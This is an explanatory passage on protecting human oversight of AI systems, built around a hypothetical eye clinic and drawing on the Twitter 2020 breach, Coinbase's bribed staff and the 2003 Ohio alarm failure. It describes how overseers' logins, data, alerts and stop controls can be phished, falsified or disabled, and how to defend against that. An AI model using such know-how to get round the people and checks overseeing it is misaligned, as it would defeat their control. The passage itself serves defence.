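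Guards at high-security sites present a similar problem, because they need wide access to do their job. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Bunn and Sagan, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. It also describes the murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984 by two of her bodyguards, after officials had strengthened her security against outside attack. The 41% figure leaves out the thefts that guards prevented, so it doesn't mean that the facilities would have been safer without them, but it does suggest that an organisation should not exempt its protectors from suspicion. For the clinic, this means counting the doctor and the safety officer among the people who could do harm, however much it trusts them.

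The other condition, reliance, matters because oversight is rarely an organisation's only safeguard. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, describe oversight as interdependent with other measures for reducing risk. If the clinic's director skips the yearly accuracy test because a doctor checks every scan, a breach of the doctor's oversight tools leaves the clinic without either safeguard.

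Relying on oversight can also lead a clinic to buy a system it would otherwise have rejected. The vendor's weaker system is wrong on 20% of scans. With the doctor's normal review, it would leave 660 wrong results a year, fewer than the 800 she would produce alone at an error rate of 8%, so the clinic might reasonably buy it. If a breach then cut her hit rate to 10%, 1,960 wrong results would remain, more than twice as many as without the AI system. The better system would leave 552 wrong results during a breach, which is still fewer than 800. Whether patients end up worse off therefore depends on what the clinic would have done without oversight to rely on.

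Misplaced reliance is common in physical security. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of seal meant to show whether someone has opened a container. Testers could defeat every type in ways that the usual inspections would not detect. People can therefore trust an intact seal more than they should, and they can make the same mistake with 10,000 signed reports.

### The debate about adding guards

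Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that attempts to improve nuclear security can backfire. After 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, and he warned that this could make the sites less secure. Don Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) summarises the three ways this can happen. The added protection may share a weakness with the old, so that one failure defeats both. People may check less carefully because others are checking too. They may also take greater risks because they feel protected. Norman's example of careless checking is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had helped review. It crashed in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down.

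*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested the three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a simple security system. Shared weaknesses made adding guards backfire, and careless checking made this worse. Greater risk-taking did not make adding guards backfire, which is some evidence against the idea that reliance alone can make protection worse than none. But the simulation modeled a generic system, not a hidden breach, during which people may keep relying on protection they have already lost.

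Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had given a warning but had not shown that more guards would do net harm. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn changed one assumption, having each additional guard multiply every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 instead. The force's effectiveness then peaks higher than in Sagan's version and eventually declines, but never collapses. With a factor of 0.95, it rises to almost 100%. Nobody knew which curve was right, so Bunn recommended collecting data from exercises with mock attackers. He added that a larger force can put two people on every critical task, which helps against a traitor among the guards.

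Bunn's reply also applies to the clinic. If the only danger were a year of falsified information that cut the doctor's hit rate to 10%, her review would do more harm than good on average only if such breaches occurred in more than four years out of ten. That is a strong argument for keeping the review and securing it. The margin is much smaller for a misused override. If someone falsified 1,000 correct reports in a year, one such year in nine would cancel the benefit of the review. Insecure oversight can therefore be worse than none in some arrangements, and this becomes more plausible the more an overseer can do without anyone else's consent.

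### From an abstract model to a clinic's own

The clinic cannot use the threat model to estimate how often such breaches happen, because Ditz and colleagues derived their threats from an abstract diagram and the security literature, without data on actual attacks on human oversight. They call their list a starting point, to which each organisation has to add the threats that come with its own software and hardware. For the eye clinic, they give one example per STRIDE category, because a complete analysis could fill dozens or even hundreds of pages.

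They also do not rank the threats, but recommend that practitioners estimate how easy each one is to exploit and how much damage it could do. The clinic might put the chance of a week-long outage at 50% a year. If it passed on the AI output unreviewed during that week, it would have about two additional wrong results, so the expected damage is about one wrong result per year. It might put the chance of year-long falsification at only 2%, but with 260 additional wrong results, the expected damage is about five. On these guesses, the rarer threat deserves more attention. If the chance of falsification were 0.4%, however, the expected damage from the two threats would be about equal, and the clinic probably has no evidence to distinguish 2% from 0.4%.

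Nuclear regulators deal with a similar lack of data by defining what Bunn calls a design basis threat, which is the number and capabilities of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. A clinic could likewise decide that its oversight has to withstand a dishonest employee and a criminal gang, but not a foreign intelligence service. Bunn describes the choice as inevitably political, because it means balancing what operators must spend on security against the risk that everyone else must accept. The clinic's patients bear much of that risk, so the business director should not make the choice alone.

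The safeguards in the table are also untested in this setting. Ditz and colleagues regard them as a minimum and leave the question of how well they protect oversight to future research. Some could hinder oversight. Norman warns that the most dedicated workers will defeat security measures that keep them from doing their job, and Ditz and colleagues concede that a ban on connecting any external device could make the clinic's equipment unusable. If a security check took up one of the doctor's three minutes for each scan and lowered her hit rate below 48%, the clinic would have more wrong results than with no review, even without an attack.

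## Protecting overseers' accounts and their independence

A doctor's login to the oversight tools lets her see patients' scans and change their reports. It also works as her signature, because the referral office acts on a changed diagnosis under her name without asking who typed it. Anyone who steals the login can see the scans and change the reports, and the office will act on those changes as if she had made them.

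Ditz and colleagues describe how an attacker might get a doctor's password. The clinic's doctors can work from home through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection to the clinic's network. The attacker emails a doctor, posing as the clinic's IT support, and tricks her into revealing her VPN password. He can then log in as her and will probably reach the oversight tools and the stored retinal scans.

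The doctor can still decide for herself, but she loses self-control in the sense that somebody else can act in her name. Suppose she finds fluid under a patient's retina and orders treatment, and an hour later the thief changes the report to "no disease". According to the record, she changed her mind, and the patient goes untreated.

The theft also makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. The doctor may have to prove that she was not at the keyboard when someone falsified a report. Once the clinic knows about the theft, a careless doctor could blame the thief for her own mistakes. If the thief had access for three months, about 2,500 reports would be in doubt, and rereading them at nine minutes each would take 375 hours.

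### The Twitter breach of 2020

On 15 July 2020, attackers used stolen staff logins to take over the accounts of well-known Twitter users. Twitter's internal tools let staff intervene in other people's affairs, much as overseers of an AI system can, though the case did not involve AI oversight. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates several of the cryptocurrency companies affected, investigated the breach. *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report* (Cooley, 2020) summarises the findings.

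The attackers phoned employees and claimed to work in Twitter's IT department. VPN problems had been common since staff began working remotely, according to a passage of the report quoted in National Law Review, so a call about them was plausible. The callers sent employees to a copy of Twitter's VPN login page. As employees typed their passwords into the copy, the attackers entered them on the real page. Twitter's system then asked the employees to confirm the login, as it would for a genuine one, and some did. Four employees gave up their credentials.

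The attackers next searched Twitter's systems for employees who had access to the tools they wanted, so the first login they stole did not need that access. In the clinic, they might start with a receptionist's account and use it to reach the safety officer's. The attackers compromised 130 user accounts, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck. They used accounts such as Barack Obama's to promise to double any bitcoin that people sent them, and stole more than $118,000. The department found that Twitter had inadequate access controls and security monitoring, and no chief information security officer.

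### Individual accounts and a login that resists phishing

Each overseer needs their own account. If three doctors share a login, the clinic can't tell which of them changed a report, and it can't block one without blocking all three. In its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology aims to prevent theft of credentials and acknowledges that few technical controls can stop people from sharing them willingly. Doctors are more likely to share a login if logging in takes a minute, so making it quicker may prevent more sharing than a rule would.

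The guidelines, whose current edition NIST completed in July 2025, define three levels of assurance. Level 1 accepts a password alone. Level 2 requires two kinds of proof, such as a password and a device, and organisations must offer at least one option that resists phishing (tricking people into giving away their credentials). Level 3 requires phishing resistance and a cryptographic key that nobody can copy from its device. US federal agencies must require phishing-resistant logins for their staff even at level 2. A European clinic doesn't have to follow these rules, but they are a useful benchmark.

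With a typical security key, the clinic's login page sends a random number, and the key signs it with a secret that never leaves the device. The browser ties the signature to the address of the page the doctor is visiting. If she is on a fake page, the address is wrong and the attacker gets nothing that the real page will accept. The method used against Twitter would fail here, although it works against passwords, typed codes, and simple requests to confirm a login.

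An attacker may then phone the IT department, pretend to be the doctor and ask for a replacement key. The clinic should hand over new keys in person, because even the strongest login won't protect the account if an attacker can get a key by phone.

### The evidence on phishing training

Cooley concludes from the Twitter breach that regular training in spotting phishing is critical. Ditz and colleagues also recommend training, including simulated phishing campaigns. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, provides the best evidence on whether such training works in a hospital. It analyses an experiment in which UC San Diego Health sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees in eight monthly campaigns between January and October 2023.

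The hospital assigned employees at random to five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked on a link in one of the emails saw an error page. Those in the other four groups saw training material, which was either static or interactive, and either general or specific to the email that had fooled them. On average, the trained groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The wording of the email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook account, compared with 31% for one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

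Suppose an attacker writes to ten members of the clinic's staff, each with a 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 65%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, it only falls to 58%. These figures assume people click independently, but they show why a modest improvement per person gives an organisation little protection.

One reason for the weak effect is that few people read the material. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who had completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to click later than those who had seen one without finishing it. The interactive content may have helped, since completing static training brought no such advantage, but the employees who finished may also have been more careful to begin with.

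Ho and colleagues also found no link between how recently employees had taken the compulsory annual security course and how often they clicked on phishing emails. Everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. In an earlier experiment, reported in Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun's *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), 801 employees who were offered voluntary training after a click fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 employees who were not offered it.

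Neither result shows that all training is useless. The San Diego experiment counted clicks, not passwords entered, and did not test whether training helps staff report an attack quickly. It also didn't cover phone calls like those to Twitter's employees. But the clinic should not rely on training to keep an attacker out when a security key can protect the doctor's login even after she has clicked. Ho and colleagues likewise expect technical measures to be a better investment, though they didn't test any. Training time would be better spent on what to do after a suspicious call or a mistaken click.

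### Separate rights to view, override and change settings

A stolen account does less damage if it has few rights. Under the principle of least authority, each account can do only what its holder's work requires. The clinic could divide the rights like this:

| Account | View | Override | Change settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Her own patients' scans | Her own patients' reports | No |
| Clinical safety officer | Statistics and a sample of scans | No | Can restrict or suspend the AI system alone, but needs a second person to restore it |
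| Medical director | Cases that staff escalate | Reports on those cases | Can approve restoring the AI system |
| IT administrator | No scans | No | Can block accounts alone, but needs a second person to create one for an overseer |
| Business director | Yearly totals | No | No |

Anyone can still use the stop control if they see immediate danger. The IT administrator can't create an overseer's account without a second person, because he could otherwise give himself a doctor's account and gain every right he lacks in the table.

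Time limits on changes help too. If a doctor can change a report only on the day of the scan and the next working day, a thief who briefly controls her account can alter about 80 results instead of all 10,000 from the past year. A colleague would have to approve later corrections. That takes an honest doctor some extra time, but such corrections should be rare.

### One person to stop, two to restart

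*SP 800-53*, NIST's catalogue of security controls, includes dual authorization, which requires two authorised people to approve a command before it takes effect. According to the control's text, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, this reduces the risk from insiders. It also protects against outsiders, who would have to steal two logins instead of one.

But a second approval takes time. In the earlier example of an AI agent that acts every 2 seconds, the agent takes 34 actions before one person can stop it. If a second person needs another 60 seconds to agree, the agent takes 64 actions, and if they need another ten minutes, it takes 334. The control catalogue tells organisations to consider this risk where safety may require an immediate response. A security guide on the website STIG Viewer (2012) advises against dual authorization in such cases.

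The clinic can avoid most of the conflict by letting one person stop the AI system and requiring two to restart it. Suppose the safety officer and the medical director can each be reached 90% of the time, independently of each other. Then at least one is available to stop the system 99% of the time, but both are available to approve a restart only 81% of the time. A delayed restart is acceptable because the doctor can read urgent scans herself in the meantime.

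This arrangement makes wrongful stops easier than wrongful restarts. If each of the two accounts has a 2% chance of being misused each year, the chance that at least one is misused is about 4%, and the chance that both are is 0.04%. The real chance of both being misused is higher, because the same phishing email could fool both people or the same manager could pressure both. A wrongful stop postpones 14 of the clinic's scans a day, but a wrongful restart could expose every patient to a faulty system.

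As with the self-driving car, stopping is not always safer, so one person should be able to order a stop alone only if it leads to a safe state. For other changes, the clinic should ask whether they increase the risk to patients. Switching off a warning tool should need two people because it removes a safeguard, while one person should be enough to restrict the AI system to fewer diseases.

The second person must also have enough information to evaluate the decision rather than just sign off on it. Before approving a restart, the medical director should see why the safety officer suspended the system, what the vendor changed, and how the system now performs on the scans it had misread.

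### Short sessions and fast revocation

A secure login does not help if the doctor leaves her workstation open, because a patient can then use her session without a password. Ditz and colleagues point out that hospitals often leave patients alone in consulting rooms because they are short of staff.

At level 2, NIST recommends that people log in again after 24 hours at most, or after an hour without activity. At level 3, the overall limit is 12 hours and the recommended limit for inactivity is 15 minutes. A stranger could still misuse an open session within 15 minutes, so the doctor should lock the screen whenever she leaves the room. If she logs in again for each of her 40 scans, ten-second logins take less than seven minutes a day. One-minute logins would take 40 minutes and give her a good reason to leave the session open.

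When somebody tells the clinic about a lost key or a suspicious call, it must be able to block the account immediately, even at night. It must also end any open sessions, because an intruder who is already logged in may not need the password again. An intruder who changes one report a minute could alter 15 reports if the clinic responds in 15 minutes, and 480 if it takes eight hours. The attack on Twitter went on in public for several hours.

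An attacker could also get the doctor's account blocked by falsely reporting her key as stolen, which could leave the AI output without review. The clinic therefore needs a colleague who can take over her scans while the IT administrator checks the report. Otherwise, it has to hold back the AI output until she can log in again.

### Emergency access and its review

These safeguards can also lock out an honest overseer. If the login server fails or the doctor breaks her key, she loses causal power just as she would in an attack. Ditz and colleagues do not discuss this, but a common solution is "break-glass" access, named after the glass panel on a fire alarm. The clinic could keep several numbered security keys in sealed envelopes, along with a workstation that works without the usual login server.

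An emergency key might let the holder view scans, correct reports and stop the AI system for four hours. It should not let her restart the system, change its settings or create accounts. She writes down her name and reason when she opens the envelope, and using the key alerts the safety officer immediately. Nobody has to approve this in advance, because staff may be unable to reach the person who would approve it.

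On the next working day, someone who did not use the key compares the activity record with the stated reason and looks at every report that changed. The clinic then replaces the key and the envelope. This review works if staff use emergency access a few times a year. If they use it every week because the normal login is slow, the reviewer will get used to it and a thief's use of the key will look routine. In that case, the clinic should fix the normal login rather than add more steps to the emergency one.

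A review can correct a false report, but by then a patient may have received the wrong treatment. That is a reason to limit what the emergency account can do.

### Coercion, bribery and conflicts of interest

A security key can show that the doctor logged in, but not that she acted freely or honestly. Dividing authority between two people offers some protection, since a criminal would have to threaten or bribe both of them to get the clinic to restart a faulty AI system. But the doctor can still falsify a report on her own, and if the safety officer checks a random 5% of reports, she has a 95% chance of missing it.

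Ditz and colleagues recommend countering coercion with training that prepares overseers for threats, a procedure for reporting threats to others, and secure whistleblowing channels. The doctor should be able to reach someone outside her line of management at any hour and hand over the patient's case without giving a reason on screen. The clinic should also promise not to punish her for falsifying a report under threat if she tells the clinic promptly. Otherwise the criminal can also threaten to expose the first false report.

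A bribe may not be obvious. For example, the vendor could pay the safety officer for lectures, and she might then wait another month before suspending its product. Ditz and colleagues call for clear policies on conflicts of interest and compulsory disclosure. The rules should cover gifts, fees, shares and relatives who work for the vendor. Disclosure alone doesn't make her impartial, so the medical director also has to give the decision to someone else. A briber may also only want to see patients' files, in which case there is no false diagnosis for anyone to find.

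Rotation makes bribery less reliable. The NIST control catalogue suggests rotating dual authorization duties to reduce the risk of collusion. If the same two people always approve a restart, an attacker knows whom to bribe. If the clinic draws two people at random from six, an attacker who has bribed two of them has a one in 15 chance that both will be on duty. With three people to draw from, the chance is one in three, so a small clinic might share the duty with a neighbouring one. The drawback of rotation is that each person gets less practice and knows less about the system's recent faults.

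Because the doctor also has a stake in her own earlier decisions, Ditz and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight so that she isn't the only person who could discover a mistake.

### Instructions to approve and the right to refuse

Pressure from a manager is harder to recognise than a threat from a criminal, because giving instructions is part of a manager's job. The doctor's 492 overrides a year take 82 hours at ten minutes each. A business director who considers only her time could save those hours by telling her to accept the AI output. The clinic would then have 400 wrong results a year instead of 292. The director could have much the same effect by requiring her to justify every override in writing, but not requiring this when she accepts an output.

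Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires overseers to have the necessary authority, but a doctor has little authority if her manager can order her to accept an output. The clinic should therefore give overseers a written right to refuse. A doctor could decline to sign a report she believes is wrong, and the safety officer could decline to restart a system she believes is unsafe. A manager who disagrees would have to record the instruction and his reasons under his own name, and another qualified person would decide. He could not pass the case to a more compliant colleague.

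The right needs some limits. The doctor would have to hand the case over promptly, because a refusal must not leave a patient without a diagnosis. An overseer could also refuse out of convenience or stubbornness, so she should record her reasons too. The clinic should not count refusals against her in decisions about pay, shifts or promotion, since few people would use a right if they lost their next contract for it.

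Someone independent has to hear complaints about a manager who ignores these rules. In a large hospital, the doctor could take a complaint about the business director to the medical director. But Ditz and colleagues note that one person may hold both posts, especially in a small clinic. The doctor then needs a contact outside the clinic, such as a professional body or a regulator, and the clinic should give her the name in advance.

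## Protecting the personal data overseers use

A secure login keeps strangers out of patients' files, but a doctor overseeing an AI system still has to open them. For example, a small pocket of fluid under the retina that has been unchanged for three years means something different from one that was absent last month. The AI system receives only today's images, so the doctor needs the earlier ones to check its suggestion. Ditz and colleagues note that judging a medical AI system's decisions takes detailed knowledge of the patient. In Gaube and colleagues' head-CT case, radiologists also compare the AI output with earlier images and the clinical context.

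The overseer of a mental-health chatbot may need even more intimate information. A user who writes "I can't go on like this" may be talking about a job or about suicide, and the overseer can tell which only from the surrounding messages. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 conversations involve someone in danger. Overseers who read everything could catch all 50, but nobody's conversation would be private. If they read only the conversations flagged by a filter, and it flags 90% of those 50 and 2% of the rest, they would read 244. This would keep 9,751 harmless conversations private, but the overseers would miss five people in danger.

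Sometimes people can oversee a system that uses their own data. In automated insulin delivery, another case from Gaube and colleagues, a patient with diabetes wears a glucose sensor and a pump, and checks the suggested doses against how he feels. Nobody else needs his readings minute by minute. His doctors review them every few months, although gaps in the record, such as an illness he didn't enter, can make the readings hard to interpret.

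An eye patient cannot read his own scan, so the clinic has to decide how much of his data the doctor sees. If hiding the earlier scans and medical history lowered the share of errors she catches from 75% to 60%, she would miss 160 errors a year instead of 100, and the clinic would have 352 wrong results instead of 292. But if she can see everything, anyone who misuses her account can also see it, including records of illnesses unrelated to the patient's eyes.

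### Disclosure, alteration and loss of access

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach includes the destruction, loss or alteration of data as well as unauthorised disclosure or access, each of which affects oversight differently.

Disclosure harms patients directly. An employer could learn that a driver is losing his sight, or a fraudster could phone a patient, quote his diagnosis and demand payment for treatment. There is good evidence that criminals use stolen data this way. Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) describes how criminals bribed the cryptocurrency exchange's support staff for customer data. The company promised to reimburse customers whom the criminals tricked into sending money.

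A leak may also weaken oversight. A patient who has read about one may not tell his doctor that straight lines look bent, for fear of losing his driving licence. The doctor would then miss a sign that no computer in the clinic could have given her. This is an inference, since Ditz and colleagues did not test whether leaks make patients withhold symptoms.

Altered data leads the doctor to a wrong judgement while she believes she is well informed. If someone replaces last year's scan with one that already shows fluid, new fluid looks old and stable, which gives her a reason to accept the AI system's mistake. A receptionist can cause the same error by accidentally filing a scan under another patient with the same name. The evidence for this is indirect, because the radiologists tested by Spitzer and colleagues often followed wrong diagnoses from an AI system rather than false information in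 a patient's record. A false record might mislead doctors more easily, since few would think to check it.

When the doctor loses access to the data, she at least knows that something is missing. If ransomware locks the archive, she can still look at today's scan and question the patient, but she can't tell whether the fluid is new. This reduces her epistemic access almost by definition. It is less clear how many more errors she would miss, and the drop to 60% is an assumption.

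### What the GDPR requires

The principle of data minimisation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. The word "adequate" sets a minimum, though organisations tend to concentrate on the limit. If a clinic hid a patient's earlier scans from a doctor who needed them to check the AI output, it could hardly claim that the doctor had adequate data for oversight. The condition of epistemic access sets much the same minimum.

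Health data have stricter rules. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits their use unless an exception applies, and the clinic also needs one of the general legal grounds in Article 6. One exception covers diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services. It applies if the people handling the data have a legal or professional duty of secrecy, or work under the responsibility of a professional who has one. EU countries may add their own conditions.

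The doctor's review is part of diagnosis, so it fits this exception well. The safety officer's work probably counts as managing a health service. The vendor's engineers are harder to fit under the exception. They must either have a duty of secrecy set by law or by the rules of a competent national body, or work under the responsibility of someone who does. A confidentiality clause in their contract may not be enough. If the vendor also wants to use the clinic's scans to develop its next product, that new purpose needs its own justification, such as the patients' explicit consent.

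If a company that runs a mental-health chatbot employs overseers with no duty of secrecy, it would probably need users' explicit consent to let them read conversations, and users can withdraw that consent at any time. The company usually can't rely on an emergency instead, because the exception for protecting someone's life applies only if that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and a person typing to a chatbot usually can consent.

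The GDPR's security principle covers accidental loss and damage as well as unauthorised use, so a clinic that keeps its files secret but has no backup doesn't meet it. The accuracy principle requires the clinic to correct or erase wrong data without delay. The clinic must also be able to demonstrate that it follows these principles, which is difficult if it can't tell who opened a file.

### What each person needs to see

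The clinic can reduce the personal data its overseers use in several ways while still giving them the information they need. Pseudonymising data means replacing the details that identify a person with a code and storing the key to the code separately and securely. Aggregating data means combining many cases into totals or rates. The table shows how these methods apply to three people who deal with the AI system's errors.

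| | Treating doctor | Clinical safety officer | System developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Scan, AI output, earlier scans, complaint, medical history relevant to the eyes | Error and override rates; a sample of scans with the AI output and the final report | Misread scans, AI output, correct diagnosis, scanner settings, software version |
| Remove | Billing and insurance data | Names, addresses and phone numbers | Names, contact details, exact birth dates, free-text notes |
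| Pseudonymise | Nothing, since she has to know whose scan it is | The sample of scans | All scans, with one code for each patient |
| Aggregate | Nothing about her own patient | Rates by scanner, software version and patient group | Error rates over all scans; ages in ten-year bands |
| Show only on request | The rest of the medical file | The identity of a patient who may need to come back | Further scans, which the clinic selects |

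The doctor's column removes little because it is hard to know in advance what will matter. A patient's arthritis can matter in an eye examination, for example, because hydroxychloroquine, a drug that some arthritis patients take, can damage the retina. The clinic should therefore let the doctor open the rest of the file after entering a reason, rather than hide it altogether.

For the safety officer, pseudonyms are better than permanently removing all identifying details, because the clinic has to trace wrong results back to patients and contact them. If she reviews 5% of the reports, or 500 a year, she can expect to find about 15 wrong results. That is few enough for her to record a reason each time she requests a patient's identity.

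Gaube and colleagues warn that aggregation can hide the errors the safety officer is looking for. If the AI system's error rate rose from 4% to 20% on an old scanner that produces 200 of the year's 10,000 scans, there would be 32 more errors a year. But the overall rate would rise only from 4% to 4.3%, which could plausibly be chance. Separate figures for each scanner would reveal the problem, but very detailed figures can make patients identifiable again. If the clinic divided a week's 200 scans by two scanners, five age groups and six diagnoses, the 60 categories would average about three patients each, and some would contain only one. The safety officer can see such figures because she has a duty of secrecy, but the business director should get only yearly totals.

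The developer can usually find a fault without knowing who the patient is. But removing the name from a retinal scan doesn't make it anonymous, because blood vessel patterns differ between people and someone with another image of the same eye might match the two. The clinic should send only the scans the developer needs, through an encrypted connection. If staff have to use a USB stick, Ditz and colleagues suggest keeping a register of approved devices so that the clinic's equipment rejects all others.

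The AI system's access needs limits as well. In Ditz and colleagues' example, the system can write to the archive but not read it. A system that compared new scans with old ones would need more access, and the clinic would have to weigh the better accuracy against the larger number of files a breach could expose.

### Authorised access for sale at Coinbase

These limits matter even if every login is secure, because people can misuse access they legitimately have. Coinbase's support staff needed customers' data to do their job, just as overseers need patients' data, although the Coinbase case did not involve AI oversight.

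In a filing to the US securities regulator on 15 May 2025, Coinbase (2025) reported that someone had apparently paid several contractors or employees outside the United States to collect data from its internal systems. The data included names, addresses, images of identity documents, account balances and transaction histories. Coinbase estimated that remedies and voluntary reimbursements would cost $180 million to $400 million, but warned that this preliminary figure could change considerably.

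Coinbase said in public statements, not in the filing, that it had refused a $20 million ransom demand. It also said there that the theft affected less than 1% of the customers who make transactions in a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase suffers data breach, exposing customer information to hackers* (2025). So the theft was very expensive even though it affected a small share of customers. The criminals wanted a list of people they could contact while posing as Coinbase, according to a company statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Coinbase Reimburses Customers Following $20 Million Extortion Attempt*.

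Encryption is the only safeguard against disclosure in Ditz and colleagues' summary table, but it does little against bribed staff, who see the data in readable form. Restricting what the support staff could see and do helped more. They could not reach customers' money, and the stolen data contained no passwords and only the last four digits of social security numbers. But it did include images of passports and driving licences, which gave criminals much of what they would need to impersonate someone.

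Restricting access reduces the size of such a theft but not its likelihood. Suppose ten employees of the clinic can open files, and each has a 1% chance per year of selling everything they can see. The chance that at least one does so is just under 10%, however many files each can open. If each can open the files for all 10,000 scans, they will sell an average of 1,000 files a year. If each can open only a tenth of them, the average falls to 100.

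### Access records

Since some risk remains, the clinic needs to record who opened which file, when and why, and whether they copied or printed anything. Software can compare these records with the appointment list. A doctor who reads 40 scans a day might open two more files for good reasons, such as a call from a former patient. If she opened ten more every day, somebody should ask why. One extra file a day could pass unnoticed and would still add up to 250 a year. A doctor who photographs her own patients' files leaves no unusual record. Showing patients who has opened their files would add another check, because a patient may know he never met the person on the list.

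Coinbase's monitoring detected staff who opened data without a business need. The company dismissed them and warned the affected customers, but it concluded that the incidents belonged to a single campaign only after an extortion email on 11 May. Molly White, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, points out that Coinbase took almost five months to disclose the breach, although it has admitted that it knew of suspicious access in January. She adds that security researchers dispute the company's account of the timing. The lesson for the clinic is that whoever reviews the access records should look for connections between cases and should not review their own access.

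Access records are also personal data, about both staff and patients. The clinic should not use them to measure how quickly the doctor works. It does not keep them for that purpose, and being timed would discourage her from opening the earlier scan that might reveal an error.

### Retention and deletion

The GDPR allows the clinic to keep identifiable data only as long as their purpose requires. National laws typically require clinics to keep medical records for years, but the clinic can delete the copies it makes for oversight much sooner. If the safety officer deletes each scan from her sample after three months, she holds about 125 at a time. If she never deletes any, she will have 5,000 after ten years, and a thief who gets into her folder could steal them all.

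The clinic has to keep some data longer because errors take time to discover. The AI output should stay in the patient's medical record. The clinic also needs to keep a small, pseudonymised set of misread scans for as long as it uses the AI system, to check whether updates have fixed the faults. It should keep access records for longer than it takes to discover a theft. If it deleted them after 30 days, it could not reconstruct a five-month campaign.

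The vendor should delete its copies once it has fixed the fault, and confirm the deletion in writing. Inside the clinic, automatic deletion on a fixed schedule is safer than letting staff choose what to delete, because someone who has made a mistake could erase the scan that proves it. The safety officer should be able to postpone the deletion of a case she is still investigating, provided she records the reason and a new date.

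## Protecting monitoring tools, logs and stop controls

Everything an overseer relies on, including screens, alerts, logs and stop buttons, is useful only if nobody has tampered with it and it is available when needed. For example, a record of who opened a patient's file doesn't help if someone has altered it or staff can't read it when they need to.

In the eye clinic, six links carry information from the AI system to the doctor and back. A data feed brings the scan and the AI output to the oversight tools, and a display shows both to the doctor. Alerts flag suspicious cases, and decision support helps her judge them. If she intervenes, her command goes back to the systems that hold the report, and she receives confirmation that it took effect. The table shows what she might do if a link fails.

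| Link | False information | Missing information | Late information | How staff could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data feed | She checks the AI output against another patient's scan | She reads the scan unaided or waits | She approves an output that the AI system has since changed | Compare names, times and the number of scans with the scanner's own list |
| Display | She sees healthy slices and accepts "no disease" | She takes an empty field for a normal finding | She judges the previous patient's images | A clock on the screen that runs only while data arrive |
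| Alerts | She wastes time on correct outputs and starts ignoring alerts | She assumes that all is well | She finds the error after the report has gone out | A test alert every morning |
| Decision support | She studies the highlighted region and misses fluid elsewhere | She decides more slowly, from the images alone | She decides without it | Scans with a known diagnosis |
| Command | Her correction changes another patient's report | The wrong diagnosis reaches the referral office | The office acts before the correction arrives | Compare a sample of corrections with the reports the office received |
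| Confirmation | She moves on although nothing has changed | She phones the office to make sure | She presses the button again and may undo the correction | Read the result back from the office's system |

Missing information is most dangerous when it looks like good news. The doctor notices a black screen because it stops her from working, but a broken warning tool looks the same as a day without problems. If the tool normally raises about five alerts a day, a day with none should happen by chance only once or twice a year, so she has good reason to report it. If the tool raises only two alerts a month, she can't learn anything from a day without one, and only a test alert can show that the tool still works.

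Delay matters more when the AI system is fast. Suppose an AI agent acts every 2 seconds and its overseer's display is five minutes behind. Even if she responds to an action as soon as she sees it, the agent will already have taken 150 more.

Confirmation that an override worked should come from the place where the command takes effect. If the override button shows a success message just because it was pressed, a doctor using it can't tell whether the command took effect.

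### The Ohio alarm failure of 2003

Official investigators have examined how such faults affected staff in electricity control rooms in the two cases below, neither of which involved AI. On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit parts of the United States and Ontario where about 50 million people lived, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Power took four days to return in some parts of the United States.

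The blackout of August 14, 2003 began in Ohio. The alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company there, stopped working at 14:14, and the operators did not suspect this for about an hour and a half. On a typical day, scores of routine alarms would have arrived in that time, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the final report by NERC, which is responsible for the reliability of the North American grid. The operators could still look up individual lines on their screens, but they had no overview that would show a failure at a glance. Paper charts kept scrolling, but their pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement, and the Task Force found no sign that anyone noticed.

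Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major transmission lines failed after contact with overgrown trees. A neighbouring company had already phoned about a brief failure on one of them at 14:27. The FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant and did not investigate why it disagreed with his own tools. The regional coordinator, whose job was to watch the wider grid, used a monitoring tool that did not receive outage data in real time. NERC concludes that, with current data, the tool would have shown by 15:10 that losing one more line would overload another.

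FirstEnergy's IT staff responded to a server failure at 14:54 and had the main server running again by 15:08. But they did not test the alarm software, which was still not working, and there is no indication that they told the operators about the failure. A full test at 15:08 would have revealed the fault and given the operators 58 minutes to act before 16:06, when another line failed and the cascade became very difficult to stop. Instead, 24 minutes remained when an operator told the IT staff about the alarms at 15:42.

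NERC lists the lack of any check on the alarm software as one of several causes, each of which it considers necessary for the blackout. This assumes that better-informed operators would have acted in time, which is plausible, but nobody can test it. It is clearer that the operators lacked epistemic access, since they had working controls but did not know they needed to use them.

### The attack on Ukrainian electricity companies in 2015

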